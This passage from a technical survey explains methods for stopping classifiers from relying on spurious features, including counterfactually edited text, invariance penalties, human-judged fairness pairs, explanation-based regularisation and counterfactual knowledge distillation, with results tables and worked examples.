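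To find out why, they tested how well they could predict a stop's location. The officers' observations alone gave 61.3% accuracy, and adding the words in the workers' answers raised this to 64.8%. Adding the outcome of the stop instead, which the workers had been shown, raised it to 65.9%. The answers may therefore have carried little information about location beyond the outcome. Shuffling the answers removed the gain in robustness, so they mattered to the training, but this could be because they reflected the outcome rather than because the workers had identified how the two boroughs differed.

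## Text pairs that people edit or judge

People can also show which features matter by changing an example. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews until the opposite label was correct. One review mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Both are about a sports film, so the subject can't explain why one is negative and the other positive.

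Editors had to make the new label apply, keep the review coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Their edits produced 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training. Editors spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it.

Workers also edited examples of natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. The premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". One worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Workers made four edits to each of the 1,666 training examples, two to the premise and two to the hypothesis.

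The table shows accuracy on film reviews for a linear classifier whose only input is which words occur, and for BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original text | Linear, edited text | BERT, original text | BERT, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
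| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

After training on original reviews alone, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It relied partly on words like "romantic" and "horror", which were correlated with good and bad ratings respectively. Editors didn't change these words, so in the original and edited reviews combined, they occur about equally often with both labels and no longer help predict the label. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two points, compared with training on the same number of original reviews.

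The high scores on edited text may partly reflect familiarity with the editors' habits, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. Training on the combined set instead of the same number of original reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

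### Pairs whose label changes and pairs whose label stays

When an edit to a text flips its label, the edited words are relevant to the label, and training on such edits corrects a model that reacts too little to relevant changes. Training on edits that leave the label unchanged, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, corrects a model that reacts too much to irrelevant ones.

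Either kind of pair can enter training as extra data, with the new label on the edited text if the label changed and the old one if it did not. If the label stays, training can instead penalise the model for giving the two texts different outputs, as *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes under the name *counterfactual logit pairing*:

$$\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(f(x),y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(s,s')}\lVert l(s)-l(s')\rVert_2$$

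Here $l(s)$ is the list of class scores that the classifier gives text $s$, before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty requires only a human judgement that $s$ and $s'$ are similar enough to deserve the same label, not the correct label itself. The two versions of the sports review have different labels, so applying the penalty to them would wrongly teach the model to ignore "worst". For pairs with different labels, *PairCFR* (2024) adds contrastive learning, which pushes their representations apart.

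### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what a model should achieve on pairs whose label stays. Let $Z$ be a feature that should not count, such as a film's genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$ and all else were equal. They call $f$ *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ when changing $Z$ alone never changes the prediction:

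$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all values } z, z'$$

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each review, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of it that researchers can check without edited text, as long as the dataset includes $Z$. The consequence depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

In predicting a film's star rating from a review, the label causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. Suppose 80% of comedies but only 40% of horror films in the data have positive ratings. A classifier that is always right without using genre will still predict "positive" twice as often for comedies as for horror films. Its predictions are independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating. Training should therefore enforce independence within each rating, written $f(X)\perp Z\mid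 Y$, where $f(X)$ is the prediction, $Z$ is the genre and $Y$ is the rating.

When the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, the text causes the label. Let $Z$ now be the review's sentiment, and suppose that book reviews tend to be positive and that book buyers give helpful votes more readily. Sentiment is then correlated with helpfulness even if readers don't care about it. The parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect are independent of it, so an invariant predictor should give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews, written $f(X)\perp Z$. Requiring independence within each class would be wrong here, because quality and sentiment are correlated among the helpful reviews. For example, a badly written review with many votes is probably about a book, and so probably positive.

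Each condition becomes a penalty on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{overall: } \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid Z{=}0),\,P(f\mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{within classes: } \sum_{y}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid Z{=}0,y),\,P(f\mid Z{=}1,y)\big)$$

To test the penalties, Veitch and colleagues added a marker to the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that it was correlated with the rating. Because ratings cause the text, the within-class penalty was appropriate. With it, changing the marker flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the overall penalty, which also reduced accuracy. They then used sentiment as $Z$ and swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. The penalty that matched the causal direction made models less sensitive to the swaps when predicting either helpfulness votes or product category.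 For product category, which influences the text, the overall penalty made the model *more* sensitive. On MultiNLI, where $Z$ was the presence of a negation word, only the within-class penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

Instead of edited pairs, this method needs the value of $Z$ for every training example, which is much the same information as a group label. People must also know whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text and, in the first case, whether $Z$ and the label are linked by a common cause or by the way the examples were selected. Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because it compares groups of texts rather than two versions of the same text.

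Causal direction also affects invariant risk minimisation (IRM). *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that when the label causes the text, how people write given their opinion stays stable, whereas IRM requires the prediction given the text to be stable. Suppose a word is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, 80% of the reviews containing the word are positive, but if only a fifth of all reviews are positive, the figure is 50%. IRM would treat the word as unstable even though people use it the same way in both cases.

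### Who decides which texts are alike

Replacing the name of one demographic group with another can change whether a comment is toxic, so pairs generated by this rule should not always get the same answer. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when it mentions "white power" instead, and complaining that a film is "so gay" is toxic, although complaining that it is "so old" isn't. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, therefore asked crowdworkers whether a toxicity classifier should treat the two comments in a pair alike.

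"Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing" generated 100,000 candidate pairs from online comments by swapping words from lists, by training a model to rewrite mentions of demographic groups, and by prompting GPT-3. Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. The majority thought it would be unfair to treat the two comments differently in 94% to 98% of pairs, depending on how the pairs were generated. Individual workers gave that answer 83% to 86% of the time.

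Asking people about all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much, so Dorner and colleagues trained a second model on 5,490 judged pairs to predict the judgements for the rest. They removed the pairs that this model predicted people would reject and trained toxicity classifiers with the logit-pairing penalty. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) and how often the classifier assigned the same label to both comments in pairs people had judged alike.

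| Pairs used in the penalty | Balanced accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Swaps of 50 identity terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Swaps from longer word lists | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All generated pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Generated pairs after filtering | 85.9% | 97.4% |

Most of the improvement came from simple word swaps, and the predicted human judgements added little. People accepted 79% of the generated pairs anyway, and the second model caught only 29% of the rest at the setting used for filtering. Judgements may matter more when the generated pairs are worse. After the researchers added 10,000 pairs that each matched a toxic comment with a non-toxic one, filtering raised balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, although results without filtering varied widely between runs.

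Judged pairs are a crude version of the *similarity metric* in the theory of individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their condition is

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

where $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person $x$, $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $d(x,y)$ is how different the two people are for the task. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Dorner and colleagues' judgements amount to setting $d=0$ for some pairs and placing no limit on the others.

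The condition is only as good as the metric, and Dwork and colleagues describe access to a metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Later methods need fewer human judgements, but someone still has to choose who makes them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies on the judgements of one fair-minded arbiter, and *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a metric from questions about three people at a time.

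That choice matters because people disagree. When Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs, the majority overturned the original judgement for 47% of them. Their participants were mostly in the United States and were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people directly affected, so the researchers warn against using the judgements in high-stakes applications. They also mention that one alternative to a majority vote is to require equal treatment whenever at least one participant asks for it.

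A system may have to change its scores much more to satisfy several groups at once than to satisfy any one of them. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives an example with four people whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two people's scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another requires the same of the middle two. A system can meet either standard by changing each score by at most 1/12, but to meet both it must change some scores by 1/4. With $n$ people, meeting every standard can take up to $n-1$ times as much change as meeting the most demanding one alone.

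### Why edited examples often fail to help

If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, edits are worth collecting only if they help more than the same number of new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made this comparison for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on either Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited examples or 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source. On MultiNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources, training on the edited set worked no better than training on the ordinary examples. It did work better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped somewhat.

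One test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces negation words without changing the answer. On this test, the model trained with edits did worse than the model trained on ordinary examples, and worse even than the one trained only on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues also found that the edited set was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

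*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) traces these failures to the relevant features that editors don't change. In its example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, just as a spurious feature would. A model trained on such pairs may learn to use only the verb and misclassify a hypothesis that wrongly mentions three children.

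A linear model makes the cost precise. Suppose the relevant features carry a total signal of 1, a spurious feature also carries a signal of 1, and editors change a share $a$ of the relevant signal. In the combined data, neither the spurious feature nor the unedited relevant features are correlated with the label, so training gives them all zero weight. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the output of the ideal model, on test data where the spurious feature is uninformative. Under their assumptions the errors are

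$$\text{without edits: }\frac16\qquad\qquad\text{with edits: }\frac12-\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Editing all the relevant features brings the error to zero, but editing less than half of the signal is worse than not editing at all. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, but the formulas give 50%.) Training on incomplete edits pushes the model to ignore relevant features that editors never changed, such as numbers, whereas a model given an incomplete list of irrelevant features can go on using the ones people forgot to list, such as snow.

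Real edits show the same pattern. Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. After training on inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, 67.8% on replaced words and 55.0% on negations. Trained on the same number of ordinary examples, it scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on those three tests. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, using more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI. But collecting more edits soon stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better.

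Part of the problem may be that there are usually many ways to edit a text to flip its label, and each editor uses only a few. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each film review and found that the places the workers changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. The final dataset kept only one of the two edited versions of each review.

Editors can also introduce spurious features or strengthen existing ones. In the inference data, the edits made the correlation between negation words and contradictions stronger. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary examples. The effect of edits also depends on pretraining. On MultiNLI as a whole, edits barely changed BERT's accuracy (60.2% compared with 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8%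 to 70.0%. The gains on film reviews therefore don't reliably predict results on other tasks or with stronger models.

### Generated edits and automatic discovery

Language models can write edits cheaply and with more variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model make larger changes than the minimal ones Kaushik and colleagues had asked for. Sentiment classifiers trained on the model's edits did better in some settings than those trained on human edits. The drawback is noise, since a generated edit may not have the intended label. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves similar texts to guide the editing, acknowledges that its data are noisier than data made under human supervision.

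Generated edits can also help after training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) change the spurious feature in each new text and average the model's predictions over the original and edited versions. For example, a model that predicts occupations from biographies might give "surgeon" a probability of 0.8 in the version about a man and 0.6 in the version about a woman. The average is 0.7 whichever version was the original. This method needs no retraining and often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, but someone must name the feature and list its possible values.

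Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this naming step as well. Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One pattern might be "the hypothesis contains a negation".
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
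3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second one checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the system concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The code sorts the training examples into groups, which replace human group labels in methods such as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

The third stage separates correlations in the data from features that a model uses. Of ten patterns found in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The best of several correction methods raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed to catch models that judge inference by shared words. On CivilComments, DFR with the discovered groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human labels. The patterns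 covered six of the eight demographic groups in the human labels but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to paired answers used to test reward models.

UNMASK can only find features that a short piece of code can detect, which leaves out topic and style. It also depends on a prior decision about what the label means. UNMASK found ten words or patterns that predicted sentiment in each film-review dataset, but none of those it could test passed the third stage. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to praise the film in another way, so the prediction should hardly change. Preserving the label protects relevant features here, but only because the language models' standard for a positive review already matches people's.

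That agreement isn't enough for toxic comments. One of the ten patterns that UNMASK confirmed on CivilComments was derogatory language, which most people would consider relevant to toxicity. A model can be right to use a feature that isn't strictly necessary for the label. With one correction method, using the discovered patterns instead of a list of single words gave higher accuracy on harmless comments about all eight demographic groups, but lower accuracy on toxic comments about every group. Whoever runs the filter has to decide whether it is worse to flag harmless comments or to miss toxic ones.

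## Marked image regions and corrected explanations

People can mark the part of a photograph that a model should ignore. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, appear with a coloured patch, such as a plaster. An ordinary network trained on this collection learned to associate patches with benign lesions. It might therefore miss a cancer in a patient wearing a plaster, and testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal this.

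One way to use a marked region in training is to compute an *explanation* of each prediction, meaning a score for every part of the image that estimates how much the prediction depends on that part. Training then penalises high scores in the marked region.

### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the *input gradient* as the explanation. It measures how fast the model's output changes when one input value, such as a pixel's brightness, changes slightly. People supply a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}=1$ if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

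$$-\sum_n\log \hat y_{n,c_n}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $c_n$ is the correct class. The first term is the ordinary loss, the second penalises gradients under the mask, and the third discourages large parameters.

Suppose a model reduces each photograph to two numbers, $x_1$ for the look of the lesion and $x_2$ for the patch (1 if present, 0 if absent). Its probability of "benign" is $\sigma(x_1+2x_2)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. For a benign lesion with $x_1=0.2$ and a patch, the probability is $\sigma(2.2)=0.90$ and the ordinary loss is 0.105. With two classes, the gradient for the patch is $(1-2\times0.90)\times2=-1.6$, which is squared to give a penalty of $2.56\lambda_1$. The lesion adds nothing to the penalty because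 its mask value is 0. A model that used $\sigma(11x_1)$ would give this image the same probability without the penalty.

Validation accuracy is again a poor guide, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss, which in this example means about 0.04.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade matched the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% on digits without squares, and marking the squares brought the score back to 96%. In a smaller test with two equally good rules, marking 50 images (0.2% of the dataset) was enough to switch the network to the other rule, as long as every training batch included some of them.

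Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without human masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another network, and repeated the process. They wanted an expert to be able to choose between models that used different features, much as in DivDis. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy on digits without squares. By the last repetition, however, the networks had started to use some of the squares again.

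### Penalising a region's contribution

Rieger and colleagues penalise how much the patch contributes to the prediction. Their explanation method, *contextual decomposition*, follows an image through the network and splits the result of every layer into a part $\beta$ that comes from the marked pixels and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. At the end, the two parts add up to the class scores. In the two-number model, the patch contributes 2 of the total score of 2.2. The penalty is

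$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\|_1$$

where $S$ is a group of pixels in image $i$ and $t_{i,S}$ is the importance that people think it should have, which is zero for a patch. The network produces $\beta$ in the same pass as its prediction. A penalty on gradients requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes much more memory.

A program marked the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into regions and selecting those whose colour was far from a typical white person's skin tone. The penalty seemed to work less well on patches close to that tone, and the colour rule could mistake darker skin for a patch.

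The table gives two scores, and better models score higher on both. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers the model finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all photographs | F1, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
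| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch photographs | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contribution penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The contribution penalty did best, but only slightly better than removing every training photograph with a patch. Losing those photographs did little harm here because benign lesions were plentiful. The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because Rieger and colleagues had too little memory to use large batches or try many settings.

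Contribution penalties can also help when there is no region to mark. In another test, each digit had its own colour in the training data, and the test data inverted the colours. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. On the digits with grey squares, models trained with either penalty reached at least 97% accuracy.

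The target importance can also be nonzero. On data about criminal defendants, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give more weight to race, so that it could learn how the other features differed between groups. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network wrongly recommended for prison fell from 47% to 39%, compared with 44% when race was hidden from the network.

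### When a small gradient proves little

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in the input, so it can be close to zero even if the model relies heavily on the patch. Suppose the two-number model uses $\sigma(20(x_2-0.5))$ in place of $x_2$. This quantity is almost exactly 1 with a patch and 0 without one, so the probability of "benign" is still 0.90 with the patch and 0.55 without it. But the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the penalty falls from $2.56\lambda_1$ to about $0.000002\lambda_1$. Even with $\lambda_1=1000$, the value Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the penalty would be only 0.002.

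Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that methods based on local explanations need a very smooth model, which lowers performance. A smooth enough model could not contain the sudden step in this example. They propose changing the irrelevant features directly and training the model to withstand the changes. For the lesions, that could mean recolouring the patch or replacing it with skin, then checking whether the diagnosis stays the same. This is close to worst-case data augmentation, where $Q(x)$ contains the versions of a photograph that differ only inside the mask. Setting $x_2$ to 0 in the example shows that the model relies on the patch. Their method improved on earlier ones and worked best when combined with an explanation penalty.

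Ross and colleagues had avoided such changes because somebody has to design them for each kind of data. As with the frequency perturbations, the test covers only the changes someone included.

Explanations can also err in the other direction, by highlighting uninformative regions. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) describes a gradient-based explanation that highlighted both the digit and an uninformative block in the same image. A heatmap that shifts to the right region after training is therefore limited evidence about what the model uses, as the title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns. Rieger and colleagues' heatmaps showed less weight on the patches, but their scores on photographs without patches are better evidence of what the model uses.

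### Masks from edited images

Masks take time to draw. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, get them as a by-product of making synthetic training images. For Waterbirds, an image generator edited the photographs according to written prompts designed to leave the bird alone. A program then compared each photograph before and after editing and set $M=1$ for pixels that had stayed about the same and $M=0$ for those that had changed. Training penalises the gradient of the correct class's score $f_y$ wherever the edited image $\tilde x$ has changed:

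$$L=\big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_{\tilde x}f_y(\tilde x)\big\|_2^2$$

Accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited photographs, and 80.7% with both the edited photographs and the penalty. These are overall accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group figures for Group DRO.

In a second experiment, Nagano and colleagues tested whether the masks mattered by pasting part of one bird photograph into another and measuring how well the trained network could locate birds. The score was 62.3% without a penalty and 65.1% with the correct masks. It was 60.5% with random masks and 61.1% when the penalty covered the whole image, so the gain depended on penalising the right pixels. Moderate errors did little harm, as enlarging or shrinking the bird region by 30% lowered performance on Waterbirds by at most 0.6 points.

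No one has to draw the masks by hand, but whoever writes the prompts has already decided that only the bird should count. If the generator alters the bird by mistake, the mask will mark part of the bird as irrelevant. The penalty still uses gradients, so the problem of flat gradients remains.

### Features that have no region

No mask can separate the tint of a microscope image from the cells, since both occupy the same pixels. *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC), a family of methods that Delzer and Bender describe and test, looks for such a feature in the network's representation. People label some images of a single class by whether they have the feature ($q=1$) or not ($q=0$). If $a$ is an image's representation in some layer, the feature's direction is

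$$v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}$$

which is the difference between the average representations with and without the feature. Using one class keeps the difference between the classes out of $v$.

*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) rescales $v$ to length 1 and gives every image the same value along it:

$$h(a)=a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v$$

Here $z$ is the average representation of images without the feature. If $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $a=(2,\,3)$ and $z=(1,\,0)$, the value along $v$ falls from 3.6 to 0.6 and the new representation is $(0.2,\,0.6)$. This removes the feature but also reduces the first number from 2 to 0.2. If that number also carried evidence of cancer, most of that evidence is lost. The method therefore assumes that useful features lie roughly at right angles to $v$.

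*Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC) keeps the representation as it is and fine-tunes the network with the penalty $(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v)^2$. This applies Ross and colleagues' idea to a direction in the representation instead of a region of pixels. Like P-ClArC, it requires someone to know the feature and label examples of it.

### Generated changes that an expert checks

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) does not need those labels. It starts from a biased network and has four steps:

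1. A generator makes a small, realistic change to each image that flips the network's prediction.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the correct class has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the new image joins the training data with the original label. Otherwise the method discards it.
4. The network trains further on the enlarged dataset.

Given a photograph of a malignant lesion, for example, the generator might add a plaster, and the network then classifies the lesion as benign. A dermatologist would still diagnose cancer, so the training data would gain a malignant lesion with a plaster, a combination missing from the original data. Delzer and Bender note that CFKD has worked even when the training data had no exceptions to the correlation, a case that the ClArC methods, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) can't handle in their set-up.

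Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers had to choose which words to edit. In CFKD, the generator produces the change and the expert only judges the result, so nobody has to think of spurious features such as plasters beforehand.

### Eight exceptions in 800 images

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with Group DRO and DFR on small, strongly biased datasets, which they consider typical of medicine. There were five tasks, each with one misleading feature:

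- Squares: judge whether a small red square is bright or dark. The brightness of the background is misleading.
- Smiling: detect smiles in CelebA portraits. The opacity of an added watermark is misleading.
- Blond: detect blond hair in CelebA portraits. Gender is misleading.
- Camelyon17: detect breast cancer in tissue samples. The tint, which differs between two hospitals, is misleading.
- Follicles: judge the growth stage of ovarian follicles. Their size is misleading.

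The first four tasks each had two versions, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matched the class in 98% of the images of each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature was present in half of the images of one class but only 2% of the other. In both versions, each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The Follicles task kept its natural, milder imbalance and had 1,507 images in total.

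Every method had to correct the same biased network. The table gives *average group accuracy*, the unweighted average of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and misleading feature. For these results, the methods that need group labels had the true ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
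| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
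| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. It had the highest worst-group accuracy in only four, while RR-ClArC had the highest in three. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue images were realistic.

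The comparison also favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network rather than a person, and had been trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave CFKD indirect access to many more examples of the rare groups. DFR had no held-out data and had to refit its last layer on images from the original training set, using only 32 in every case except Follicles. The biased network already classified most of these sets perfectly, leaving almost no error to correct. Group DRO faced a similar problem, since it normally trains a network from the start. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD.

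### Inferring the group labels

Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiment without the true group labels. They used *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps together. If a network relies on the watermark in some images and the mouth in others, their heatmaps should form separate clusters, and a person can then label a whole cluster at once.

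Labelling groups with SpRAy worked well only for Squares. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It gave no usable labels for either version of Blond, where it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the misleading feature could have found the same clusters.

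The next table gives average group accuracy for the datasets with usable labels. CFKD's results don't change, because it uses no group labels.

| Dataset | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 86.8% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 90.4% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.0% | 64.6% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
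| Follicles | 68.8% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

Most scores fell, but some rose. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points even though the inferred labels were nearly identical to the true ones, so differences of several points in either table may be due to chance.

### Choosing a model with two examples per group

Much of this instability came from the validation set. With two images in a rare group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. The symmetric datasets have two rare groups, so they have four rare images. A model that gets rare images right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If 50 settings each produce such a model, about three of the models should get all four right by luck.

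The ClArC methods are especially vulnerable to this problem because they have many settings, including which layer to search for the feature. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC had the highest validation accuracy when it changed the first layer, but the highest test accuracy when it changed the sixth. On symmetric Smiling with inferred labels, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, although another model in the top 20 by validation score did about as well as the one chosen with true labels. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with inferred labels, Delzer and Bender found that selection was basically no better than picking a model at random.

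Group DRO and DFR have fewer settings, so models that do well by chance are less of a problem for them. CFKD also selects a model without group labels, choosing the one for which the teacher most often agrees that a generated change altered the class. This requires judging generated examples instead of finding rare ones, which an expert may not be able to do.

### Rulers and chest tubes

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler way to infer labels for medical images if an expert can name the misleading feature. They study rulers in skin-lesion photographs and medical devices in chest X-rays. For example, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, so a network may detect the tube instead of the collapse.

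An expert labels 10 images for each combination of diagnosis and misleading feature, 40 in all. An existing image network turns them into representations, and the method computes one average for the images with the feature and another for those without it. Every other image gets the label of the average closer to its own representation. These labels were accurate for the devices (AUC 0.973) and less so for the rulers (0.809).

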